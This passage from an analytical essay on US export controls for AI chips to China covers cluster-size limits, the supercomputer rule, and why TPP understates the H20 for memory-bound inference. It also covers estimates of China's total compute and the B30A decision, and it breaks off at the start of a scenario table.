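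Low-communication methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. If a step takes 20 seconds and the sites combine their changes every 500 steps, each 19-minute exchange adds only about 11% to the training time. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small models this way on eight groups of chips and cut communication by a factor of 500. Later methods also compress what the sites send.

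Training loses efficiency when chips spend time waiting. Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralised training, reported in its *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) that it had trained a 10-billion-parameter model on up to 112 H100s on three continents. The chips were computing for 83% of the time, or 96% when all of them were in the United States. The model can also learn less from each token when its copies drift apart. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles and colleagues (2025) tested models of up to 10 billion parameters and found that using more copies made the result worse, but less so for larger models.

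*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a larger run, in which volunteers trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its developers called it the largest run of its kind. It used about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1 but a seventh as many as DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. The developers said the model performed competitively with centrally trained models that used similar or greater compute, so the loss of efficiency was apparently tolerable.

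Large companies with private networks can use separate data centres as one training cluster. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, across several data centres. These sites had very fast connections and updated the model in step, so the run did not test low-communication methods. A developer with slower connections still needs enough memory at each site for a complete copy of the model, which rules out very small sites for the largest models.

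### The supercomputer end-use rule

The American government has tried to limit clusters as well as chips since 2022. According to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China*, a rule against exports for supercomputers in China took effect on 21 October 2022. The export regulations define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 × 10^15 operations per second at 64 bits, or 200 × 10^15 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet, which is about the volume of 400 large server racks.

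This rule covers chips that the per-chip thresholds leave out. According to IFP, the H20 falls under a lower-level entry in the control list, either 3A991 or 4A994, and exporters may not send such items to China for use in a supercomputer. IFP's figure of 2,700 H20s per facility comes from this restriction. In early 2025, Chinese companies had orders for about 1.3 million H20s, and IFP calculated that they would have had to build around 500 separate data centres to stay within the rule. IFP thought this implausible because AI data centres benefit so much from scale.

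The figure of 2,700 depends on which of two 32-bit modes is used to measure the speed of Nvidia's chips. The faster mode, TF32, accepts 32-bit numbers but multiplies them less precisely than the ordinary mode. Dividing the threshold by the H20's 74 trillion operations per second in TF32 gives IFP's 2,700, while dividing it by the chip's 44 trillion in the ordinary mode gives about 4,500. The choice matters even more for DeepSeek's V3 cluster, which IFP also considers a likely breach. Together, its 2,048 H800s could perform about 137 × 10^15 operations per second in the ordinary mode, which is below the threshold, but about 1,000 × 10^15 in TF32, which is five times the threshold.

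The rule has other weaknesses. It measures 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, which AI developers seldom need. An operator could stay below the threshold by spreading the racks over a larger space. The rule also applies only if the exporter knows, or has reason to believe, that the buyer will build a supercomputer. IFP suggested that BIS send Nvidia a warning letter partly to establish that knowledge. Nvidia disclosed that the H20 licence requirement of April 2025 was meant to address the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The government therefore used a rule about clusters to stop sales of a chip that met every per-chip limit.

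### The limit of 12 million TPP

The limit of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP for companies from China and other restricted countries took effect on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the limit into numbers of chips. The last column below shows each number multiplied by that chip's 8-bit speed.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the limit | Combined 8-bit operations per second |
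|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 1.5 × 10^18 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 1.5 × 10^18 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 1.5 × 10^18 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 1.0 × 10^18 |

The B300's extra 4-bit capacity counts toward the limit even if a customer trains at 8 bits and doesn't use it. Such a customer gets about a third less useful arithmetic from B300s than from H100s before reaching the limit.

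The limit is low compared with the hardware that leading developers use, but a company with 757 H100s could still repeat the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3 in about five months if it matched DeepSeek's utilisation. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule let each customer receive more than twice as much without a licence, at 26,900,000 TPP a year.

Before November, a Chinese company could apparently rent any number of chips abroad, because BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules. BIS now says that a 2023 control already covered data centres where a restricted company used more than half the compute. National Law Review calls it surprising that BIS treats this part of the prohibition as retroactive. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority for the whole rule, since BIS had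 supported a bill to give it power over remote access and Congress did not pass it. A court could therefore weaken the limit.

Suppliers have to enforce the rule by finding out who a data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that knowledge includes awareness that such a use is highly probable. Holland & Knight add that the rule covers customers from unrestricted countries if they train models for a Chinese company. A data centre that later crosses the limit also needs a licence, even if it bought the chips for another purpose. National Law Review reports that operators already above the limit have 90 days to get one.

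BIS can approve clusters above the limit case by case, but The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't specify which factors will decide applications. Two exclusions also leave room for larger clusters. The rule doesn't apply to data centres in the United States, because their chips haven't been exported. It also exempts compute used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or content for users, if the supplier reports the arrangement. Katten warn that the rule's introduction seems to contradict this exemption by requiring a licence after 90 days. If the exemption stands, a Chinese social media company could lawfully use a cluster far above the limit, and regulators would have to trust that it never trained a language model there.

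Because the rule adds linked sites together, a single training run spread over 20 sites would almost certainly count as one cluster, even if they exchanged data only every few hours. But the run could be hard to detect, because each operator might see only one customer renting 700 H100s, which is below the limit, and a low-communication method would produce little traffic between the sites. Together, the 14,000 chips could perform 10^25 operations in about three weeks at 40% utilisation. The checks on customers' owners might reveal that the 20 tenants were one company, but only if somebody compared the records of different data centres.

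### Whether H20s count

Chips below the per-chip thresholds appear to be outside the limit. The rule applies to items in entry 3A090 (except the paragraph on memory), computers in the matching entry 4A090, and related items. An H20 is in neither 3A090.a nor 3A090.b, so a supplier wouldn't need a licence under this rule to send any number of H20s to a data centre.

It is also unclear whether H20s already in the building count when a supplier delivers a chip that the rule does cover. WilmerHale describes aggregate TPP as the sum over the advanced chips and listed equipment in a group, which would leave H20s out. National Law Review describes it more loosely as the sum across all the chips. The narrower reading is more likely because it matches the list of covered items. According to CustomsMobile, BIS also counted this way in an earlier programme for approved data-centre operators, adding up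 only the chips that met or exceeded the scope of 3A090.a.

On that reading, a data centre abroad could provide a Chinese company with 100,000 H20s. Their combined TPP would be about 237 million, almost 20 times the limit, and their peak arithmetic would equal that of 15,000 H100s. The L4 does count despite its lower TPP, and about 6,200 of them would exceed the limit. The supercomputer rule wouldn't prevent this, since it concerns chips destined for restricted countries themselves. BIS could still act, because the new rule lets it notify companies by letter that they need a licence for specified items.

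### Limits per facility in a proposed treaty

Some proposals would count chips in every country, including the United States. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the draft, any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. This threshold is about one forty-seventh of the American limit. The draft measures capacity in H100 equivalents, so it would also cover weaker chips, and about 107 H20s would reach the threshold.

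The draft also bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires monitoring of runs above 10^22. The limits support each other because a cluster small enough to escape inspection could hardly break the ban by itself. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. But a hundred such clusters, working together without loss of efficiency, could do it in 18 days. INTELLECT-1's developers linked servers of eight H100s each, half the proposed threshold, across three continents. Inspectors would therefore have to track chip sales as well as visit large buildings, and chips that people already own would be harder to track.

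## Workloads limited by memory rather than arithmetic

The draft treaty compares chips by arithmetic speed, so it treats about 107 H20s as equal to 16 H100s. That ratio is fair for training a model. But the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100 does, so when generating text with a trained model, the same 107 H20s could do as much work as 128 H100s. Forecasters therefore need to know which jobs are limited by arithmetic and which by memory bandwidth.

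### The roofline model

Engineers use the roofline model to estimate how fast a chip can do a particular job:

attainable performance = the smaller of peak arithmetic performance and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a job performs per byte it moves from memory. If a job performs ten operations per byte and the memory delivers 4 trillion bytes per second, the chip can't exceed 40 trillion operations per second, however many arithmetic units it has. Performance rises with intensity until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat.

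The corner of the roof is at peak performance divided by bandwidth, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* calls the critical intensity. The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, so its critical intensity is about 295 operations per byte. The H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second and has a bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second, so its critical intensity is 37. Critical intensity also differs between versions of a chip. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) gives 214 for the H100 NVL, which has faster memory and slower arithmetic than the standard H100.

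| Operations per byte | H20 (trillion operations per second) | H100 (trillion operations per second) | H20 speed relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.35 | 1.19 |
| 37 | 148 | 124 | 1.19 |
| 44 | 148 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 148 | 335 | 0.44 |
| 295 or more | 148 | 989 | 0.15 |

The H20 is up to 1.2 times as fast as the H100 on jobs that do fewer than about 44 operations per byte of memory traffic. Above that point the H100 is faster, reaching 6.7 times the H20's speed on jobs limited by arithmetic. Total processing performance (TPP) reflects only that 6.7-fold gap.

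### The intensity of token generation

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices of weights by the data for each request. Suppose a matrix has N × K weights and the chip handles M requests at once. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per request, which makes 2MNK operations. A 16-bit weight occupies 2 bytes, so the chip reads 2NK bytes. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) uses the same two quantities, and dividing one by the other gives:

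arithmetic intensity = 2MNK ÷ 2NK = M

Token generation performs about one operation per byte read for each request in the batch, so a chip serving a single request leaves nearly all its arithmetic units idle. With 32 requests, a chip performs about 32 operations per byte, and the H20 is still faster than the H100. The H100 becomes faster at about 44 requests.

Lower precision can move this break-even point. If the developer stores the weights in 8 bits and multiplies in 8 bits, the chip reads half as much, but its peak speed doubles, so the two chips still break even at 44 requests. Many developers instead store the weights in 4 bits but multiply in 16 bits. Each request then requires four operations per byte read, and the H100 overtakes the H20 at only 11 requests.

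The formula leaves out the stored context. For every token it has read or written, a model saves intermediate results called keys and values, and it reads all of them again to produce the next token. Requests can share the weights but not this store, because each user has a different conversation. For a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts the store at 1.3 gigabytes for a context of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes for about 128,000. The weights take up 140 gigabytes, so the stores for four conversations of the longer length need more memory than the weights.

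Adding requests doesn't raise the intensity of this part of the work, since each request brings its own data. The intensity depends on how many of the model's attention heads, the units that retrieve information from the context, use the same stored numbers. In this Llama model, eight heads share each set. Each stored number takes up 2 bytes and is used in two operations per head, which gives 8 operations per byte at any batch size. That is well within the range where the H20 is faster.

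Memory capacity also limits batch size. An H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and an H100 has 80, so a server with eight H20s has more room for stored contexts than one with eight H100s. The table applies the roofline separately to the weights and the stored context, using the largest batch that fits in each server. It ignores communication between the chips and other overheads.

| Context per request (tokens) | Largest batch, eight H20s | Largest batch, eight H100s | H20 output relative to H100 |
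|---|---|---|---|
| about 4,000 | 467 | 372 | 0.42 |
| about 32,000 | 58 | 46 | 1.13 |
| about 128,000 | 14 | 11 | 1.26 |

The H20 produces less than half as much text as the H100 when contexts are short and there are hundreds of simultaneous users. With long contexts, the batch can never become large enough for the H100 to use its extra arithmetic capacity.

The design of the model can reverse this result. In DeepSeek-V3, all 128 attention heads use one compressed record of the context. The record is much smaller than Llama's, but the chip performs roughly 240 operations on each byte of it. That is more than six times the H20's critical intensity but below the H100's, so a longer context makes DeepSeek-V3 slower on an H20 than on an H100. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* points out that model designers adopted such compression to save memory bandwidth. The compression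 has also made arithmetic matter more again, which puts chips like the H20 at a disadvantage.

### Which workloads favour the H20

Pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, has an arithmetic intensity far above both chips' critical intensities, because the chip processes thousands of tokens with the same weights and M in the formula counts tokens rather than users. Reading a prompt of a thousand tokens is similar, except that the chip doesn't work backwards through the model to adjust the weights. For both jobs, the H20 takes 6.7 times as long as the other chip if each reaches its peak arithmetic speed.

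A real request involves both reading the prompt and generating a response, so which chip finishes first depends on the balance between the two. The next table again uses the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It assumes batches of 32 requests, a context of about 4,000 tokens during generation, and chips that always run at their full roofline speed.

| Request | Prompt (tokens) | Answer (tokens) | H20 speed relative to H100 |
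|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a document | 4,000 | 200 | 0.22 |
| Ordinary conversation | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.78 |
| Reasoning about a short problem | 500 | 5,000 | 1.13 |

The H20 has the advantage only when the answer is about three times as long as the prompt. Such long answers were unusual for early chatbots, but reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) notes that these models often generate thousands of tokens, so generation increasingly determines how long a request takes.

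Reinforcement learning makes token generation part of training. The model writes many answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Adjusting the weights is ordinary compute-bound training, but writing the answers is token generation. A developer can start thousands of answers together, which would favour the H100, but some take far longer than others. As the short ones finish, the batch shrinks, and by the end of each round the chips are working on only a few long answers with long stored contexts. Developers also use inference chips to generate synthetic training data, according to IFP. A cap that leaves inference unaffected therefore also leaves part of the work of improving models unaffected.

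### Estimates and measurements

IFP wrote in 2025 that the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 at inference. The figure comes from an estimate that SemiAnalysis published in November 2023, before the H20 reached customers. It almost exactly matches the H20's advantage in memory bandwidth, which is 1.19 times the H100's, so it describes generation in small batches or with long contexts. It overstates the H20's relative speed for inference in general because it leaves out prompt reading.

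The roofline is only an upper limit, and chips often fall far short of it during generation. *RPU* (2026), which proposes a chip specialised for generation, reports that an H100 used only 32% of its peak memory bandwidth when several chips generated text together. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) found about 27% for a 7-billion-parameter model serving one user. Starting each small computation takes time, and the chip has too little other work to do while it waits for data.

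These losses weaken the H20's advantage more than they weaken the case against TPP. If fixed delays take up most of each step, neither extra bandwidth nor extra arithmetic capacity saves much time, and the two chips perform about equally. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* describes a test in which an H100 performed small 32-bit multiplications more slowly than an L40S, a cheaper Nvidia chip with less than half the H100's bandwidth. The test used a batch of 32, which didn't provide enough parallel work to fill the larger chip.

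Intel's Gaudi 2 is a closer comparison for the H20. Its peak speed for multiplying matrices is much lower than an H100's, but it generated text about as fast using 8-bit arithmetic, according to *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8*. The test used a small model with 8 billion parameters and 64 requests per batch. The result supports the claim that a chip with far less arithmetic capacity can keep up during generation, but a large model spread over many chips could behave differently.

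Memory bandwidth alone doesn't determine how well a chip performs at inference. SemiAnalysis puts the bandwidth of Huawei's Ascend 910C at 3.2 terabytes per second, 96% of the H100's, but IFP cites reports that the chip reaches only about 60% of the H100's inference performance. Some of the difference may come from software. A forecaster who replaced TPP with memory bandwidth alone would therefore overrate some Chinese chips.

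The matrix instruction on Nvidia's Hopper chips, including the H20, works on 64 rows at a time, which *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* identifies as a limit on text generation in small batches. If the software pads a small batch to 64 rows, an H20 takes about 1.7 times as long to do the arithmetic as to read the weights, and it loses its lead over the H100. Engineers can avoid most of the padding by swapping the roles of the two matrices, so the H20's real performance depends on how well they have adapted their programs to the chip.

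Power consumption also changes with the workload. In the *RPU* tests, the H100 drew 90% of its rated power while reading prompts but only 34% while generating text. One H20 can replace one H100 for memory-bound generation, so a developer avoids most of the extra power that training on H20s requires.

### What chip designers can do under the rules

Nvidia made the H20 by cutting down an existing chip. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) asked what a designer could achieve by designing a chip around the American rules from the start. They identified which features the rules limit, then searched many possible designs that comply.

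Such a search relies on simulation, because nobody can manufacture every candidate. The same Princeton group had already built a simulator, LLMCompass, which Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference*. It estimates how well a chip would run a language model, based on a description of the chip. Other researchers have since used it, including Atmer, Yao and colleagues (2025), who studied how on-chip memory and clock speed affect the energy and performance of prefill and decode in *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks*.

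In Ning and Wentzlaff's study, the best compliant designs were 4% faster than a restricted chip at reading the prompt, which determines how long a user waits for the first token, and 27% faster at generating the remaining tokens. A company could therefore obey the rules and still sell a chip that runs language models faster than one the rules restrict.

The difference between 4% and 27% fits the roofline. The rules leave a designer little room to add arithmetic but a good deal to improve memory. To match the restricted chip at prompt reading, however, a compliant chip would need about as much usable arithmetic, and the H20 has 15% of the H100's. The study's 27% is therefore a guide to what redesigning the memory system can gain, not a prediction of how any particular chip made for China will compare with an H100.

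Ning and Wentzlaff propose that officials start with a chip's architecture, meaning its parts and how they work together, and set limits that target the workload they want to restrict. They tested how well different measures predict performance on language models. Chips with similar theoretical arithmetic performance can differ widely in real speed. Adding architectural features to the measure narrowed that spread, by 42.4 times for the best combination they tried. A narrower spread would help both officials and forecasters, who have to infer what a chip can do from its specifications.

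Ning and Wentzlaff also show how the rules could test a chip's architectural features instead of whether a company markets it for data centres, and how they could allow gaming chips whose design makes them poor at AI. Companies would find it harder to evade such a rule by changing how they market a chip, but officials would have to understand chip design well enough to choose the right features and to revise them when AI workloads change.

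In his doctoral thesis, *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints* (2025), Ning argues that the current rules conflict with normal engineering practice. Architects usually try to make a die smaller because silicon costs money, but the density limit gives them a reason to make it larger without adding performance, as the H20 illustrates.

### Controls on memory

The American government began to restrict memory in December 2024, but not the memory inside the chips that Chinese companies were buying. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that the new paragraph, 3A090.c, covers memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A typical HBM3 stack is well over this limit, providing about 819 gigabytes per second from roughly 110 square millimetres, or about 7 per square millimetre.

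The paragraph covers HBM sold separately and exempts HBM already fixed to a processor. A Chinese chip designer could no longer freely import the stacks for its own processor, but a Chinese cloud company could still import them inside an H20. This made some sense as a measure against Chinese chipmakers, because nobody can move the memory from an H20 to a different processor, but it did not limit how fast imported chips could generate text. News of the plan had leaked almost six months earlier, which gave Huawei time to build up its stockpile.

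IFP proposed two ways to close the gap. BIS could restrict any data-centre chip that contains HBM of a kind it already controls, which would let officials reuse existing definitions. Or it could add memory bandwidth to the criteria for requiring a licence. IFP thought the second option would be more flexible, since officials could adjust the threshold as chips improve.

In April 2025 the government acted by letter instead. Nvidia told investors that the letter required a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The requirement applied to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies based there. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments. The stated concern was supercomputers, but the letter covered memory and interconnect bandwidth, which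 TPP does not measure. In July 2025, Nvidia said the government had assured the company that it would grant licences for the H20.

The January 2026 rule set a memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second for case-by-case review, which is more than 60% above the H20's bandwidth and 35% above the H200's. The thresholds in 3A090.a and 3A090.b still do not cover bandwidth. A chip with the H20's arithmetic performance and twice its bandwidth would therefore remain outside them, and the government would have to rely on letters to stop its sale.

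Low arithmetic performance would still limit that hypothetical chip. With 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 148 trillion operations per second, its critical intensity would be 18.5 operations per byte. It would be twice as fast as an H20 when serving a few users, but no faster at multiplying weights once a batch reached 37 requests. A limit on arithmetic therefore eventually restricts generation, at a point that depends on how many users a company can serve together.

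An H200 is 6.7 times faster than an H20 at training and prompt reading, but only 1.2 times faster at memory-bound generation. For a company that had been using H20s, the January rule permitting the H200 therefore offered a much larger improvement in training models than in running them.

Some people defend the earlier decision not to restrict inference chips. A reader of ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, suggests in a comment that inference may account for more than 90% of future demand for AI compute. If American companies couldn't sell to that market in China, Chinese chipmakers would earn the revenue and could spend it developing better training chips. The same reader thinks this argument fails once developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, because inference chips then help produce the next model.

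The argument also assumes that the United States mainly wants to slow training. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes a wider aim that includes keeping a lead in AI applications. Those applications depend on inference.

### Large batches and separate chips

One objection is that a well-run service processes hundreds of requests together, rather than 20. This requires more arithmetic for each byte read from memory, so the H100's faster arithmetic becomes useful again. The first server table supports this for short contexts, where the H20 produced only 42% as much text as the H100.

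Measurements confirm that larger batches increase total output, but each user's text arrives more slowly. *Following the Bottleneck* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, reports tests of the MiniMax M3 model on AMD's MI355X chips. Each chip produced 342 tokens per second with 32 simultaneous requests and 624 with 128. Four times as many requests yielded only 1.8 times as much text, and the average gap between a user's tokens rose from 22 to 49 milliseconds. Each added request probably added more work than the simple formula suggests because it came with its own prompt and stored context.

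The need for quick replies also limits batch size. SemiAnalysis gives the example of voice assistants that listen and speak at the same time, where people notice any delay. A server with eight B200s running GLM-5 has to read about 21 gigabytes of weights per token, so it could generate at most about 3,047 tokens per second for one user. That limit comes entirely from the server's memory bandwidth of 64 terabytes per second. By the same calculation, eight H20s could reach about 1,520 tokens per second and eight H100s about 1,280.

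Mixture-of-experts models make large batches harder to achieve. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight of its 256 experts, so each expert processes one thirty-second of the batch on average. An operator needs about 1,400 simultaneous requests to give each expert 44 tokens, the point where the H100 overtakes the H20, and more than 9,000 to reach the H100's critical intensity. A popular service can gather that many by spreading the experts over a large cluster, but a laboratory running its own experiments may not.

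The objection is therefore strongest for a large company with many users, short conversations and some tolerance for delay. It is weakest for long contexts in models like Llama, and for reinforcement learning once most of the answers in a round are complete.

Operators can also read prompts on one group of chips and generate answers on another. A company can then buy chips with fast arithmetic for the prompts, and a company under a cap can reserve its H20s for generating answers, which they do well. In the earlier example of an ordinary conversation, one H100 can read prompts quickly enough to supply ten H20s. Under the same ideal assumptions, those 11 chips would complete about 18% more requests than 11 H100s that each did both jobs. The operator has to send each request's stored context from one group to the other. In this example, the context is about a third of a gigabyte, which takes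 less than 10 milliseconds to send on a fast link.

A capped developer thus needs fewer restricted chips for inference if it reads prompts and generates answers on separate groups of chips. A modest stock of older or smuggled H100s could read prompts for a much larger number of H20s. Without faster chips, the developer would also have to read prompts on H20s, and services with long prompts and short answers would suffer most.

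### Adjusting a forecast for inference

A forecaster who counts H20s by TPP assigns each one 15% of an H100. To see how much this understates, suppose that a developer with H100s spends a share f of its chip time on memory-bound generation and the rest on compute-bound work. Doing the same work on the same number of H20s takes longer by this factor:

relative time = f ÷ 1.19 + (1 − f) × 6.7

The reciprocal is the H20's real value relative to an H100.

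| Share of H100 time spent on memory-bound generation | Value of an H20 by TPP | Value of an H20 for this mix of work | TPP understates by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 0.15 | 0.23 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 0.15 | 0.50 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.70 | 4.7 |

The error grows slowly at first because the compute-bound work takes up most of the H20s' time. It then rises steeply as that work shrinks.

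IFP cites two estimates of where developers are on this scale. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated in early 2024 that inference accounted for 40% of the use of his company's chips, up from 10% six or seven years earlier. Analysts expected inference to use 4.5 times as much compute as training by 2026, or about 82% of the two combined. Both are industry-wide estimates by people with an interest in the market or by outside observers, and a leading developer may use its chips quite differently. Both also count all inference, including prompt reading and large batches, which depend on arithmetic. The memory-bound share must therefore be lower, and the corresponding rows of the table are upper limits.

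The 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies wanted to buy in early 2025 equalled about 195,000 H100s in arithmetic performance, but about 1.55 million in memory bandwidth. The arithmetic figure is the better guide to how large a model the buyers could have pre-trained. The bandwidth figure is an upper limit on how much text they could have generated, relative to H100s, under conditions that suit the H20. A forecast that uses the same figure for pre-training and text generation will be wrong about at least one of them by a large factor.

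Reinforcement learning is limited partly by memory and partly by arithmetic. Suppose that generating answers takes 70% of a developer's H100 time and is entirely memory-bound, while updating the weights takes the other 30%. On the same number of H20s, the run would take about 2.6 times as long, compared with 6.7 times for pre-training. If the developer kept its H100s for the updates and used H20s only to generate answers, the cap would hardly slow the run.

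## From the permitted chip to a country's total compute

Once a forecaster knows what one permitted chip is worth, the next job is to count chips, and many of the chips that a country's developers use may never have been subject to the cap. Installed compute is a sum over four sources, where N is the number of chips from a source and P is their average performance:

installed compute = N × P (legal imports) + N × P (domestic chips) + N × P (diverted chips) + N × P (rented foreign chips) − retired chips

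Diverted chips reach the country in breach of export controls, while rented chips stay in data centres abroad that developers use remotely. A cap on chip performance directly limits only one number in this sum, P for legal imports. It can affect the others indirectly, because a buyer who can't import good chips has more reason to smuggle them, rent them or buy domestic ones.

### Estimates of China's total

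ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total compute up to about the start of 2026. The total is in H100 equivalents, which count each chip as its peak 8-bit speed divided by that of an H100.

| Source | H100 equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Diverted chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 |
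| Rented foreign chips | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Legal imports make up only about a sixth of China's total compute. They include nearly 1.5 million H20s, but each runs at 15% of an H100's speed, so together they add 224,000 H100 equivalents, or 8% of the total. ChinaTalk doesn't subtract chips that have worn out, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower.

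The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also estimates about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, working backwards from the compute that Chinese models need. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method has to assume what share of all China's chips is in use at any moment. The central assumption is 20%, within a range of 10% to 30%, and each percentage point changes the estimate by about 186,000.

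A reader of the first article points to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 × 10^21 operations per second at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the operations are 16-bit, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million in China, and half as many if they are 8-bit. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds from customs records that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The world had 20 million H100 equivalents at about the end of 2025, and 10% of that would be 2 million.

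For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind alone had between 1 and 2.5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. All of China's developers together may therefore have had little more compute than one leading American laboratory.

### Which constraint binds

The number of chips a buyer can use depends on whatever runs out first:

N = the smallest of (budget ÷ price per chip), (chips on sale) and (electricity ÷ power per chip)

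For a country that makes its own chips, the number on sale depends in turn on the supply of logic dies and memory.

How much the cap reduces a country's total compute depends on which of these limits applies. An H200 has 6.7 times the arithmetic performance of an H20, so if buyers can get only a fixed number of chips, having to take H20s divides their compute by 6.7. If electricity is the limit, their compute falls by a factor of about 3.8, because H20s use less power, so buyers can run more of them.

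If money is the limit, total compute depends on performance per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the B300 offered 5.16 times as much performance per dollar as the H20, and that the gap fell to 2.57 once the H200 became the best permitted chip, so a dollar spent on H200s buys about twice as much compute as a dollar spent on H20s. A rich company that can buy as many H20s as it wants can get the same compute by spending about twice as much, in which case the cap raises its costs without reducing its compute.

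These per-dollar gaps depend on the B300's 4-bit score, as the per-chip gaps did. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) gives prices of about $53,000 for a B300 and $10,000 to $13,000 for an H20. At those prices, the per-dollar gap between the two chips is a factor of 4.5 to 5.8 if the B300 is scored at 4 bits, and 2.9 to 3.7 if it is scored at 8 bits.

China seems to be short of chips. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that by the end of October 2026 sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. Prices of ageing hardware don't normally triple when buyers are short of money. The article also reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that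 American rules allow, at a total list price of over $35 billion.

Scarcity also lowers performance per dollar. An H200 server priced at $900,000 offers about a sixth as much TPP per dollar as a B300 server at $530,000, IFP's estimate of the American price. At the May 2025 price of $400,000 to $500,000, the H200 server would have offered about a third as much.

Electricity is less of a problem, since China generates several times as much as the United States. Money is harder to rule out as a constraint over a longer period. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire notes that American cloud companies spend seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese rivals, mainly because the Chinese companies can't buy enough chips. But Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI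 and Anthropic combined, so they might not match American spending even if they could get the chips.

### The decision on the B30A

IFP's report examines the choice the American government faced in October 2025 over whether to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, the proposed single-die chip with half the B300's performance at roughly half the price.

A buyer would need twice as many B30As to build an equally powerful cluster. IFP estimated that this would double the cost of networking, raise the cost of servers by 10% and cut the cost of energy by 20%. It then weighted each change by that item's share of the cost of a typical large cluster:

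0.71 × 1.1 (servers) + 0.19 × 2 (networking) + 0.10 × 0.8 (energy) ≈ 1.24

The report rounds this to a premium of about 20%. A cap that halves each chip's speed would thus have raised the cost of compute by only a quarter. The estimate assumes that Nvidia would charge the price the press had reported, and that B30A and B300 servers would differ in price and power as H20 and H200 servers do.

IFP also modelled how many chips each country would acquire in 2026. It estimated American output from Nvidia's sales and its share of advanced packaging capacity, and arrived at the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s. It put Chinese output at 167,000. Of the American-designed chips that didn't go to China, it assumed that the United States would get 75% and its partners the rest. With a complete ban and no smuggling, the American advantage is therefore:

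(6.89 million × 0.75) ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31

In the other scenarios, China gets more chips. Manufacturers make extra chips to meet Chinese demand if supply is elastic, but if it is inelastic, each chip sold to China leaves one fewer for everyone else.

| Scenario for 2026 | Chips that China obtains, as a share of planned output | US advantage, elastic supply | US advantage, inelastic supply |
|---|---|---|---|
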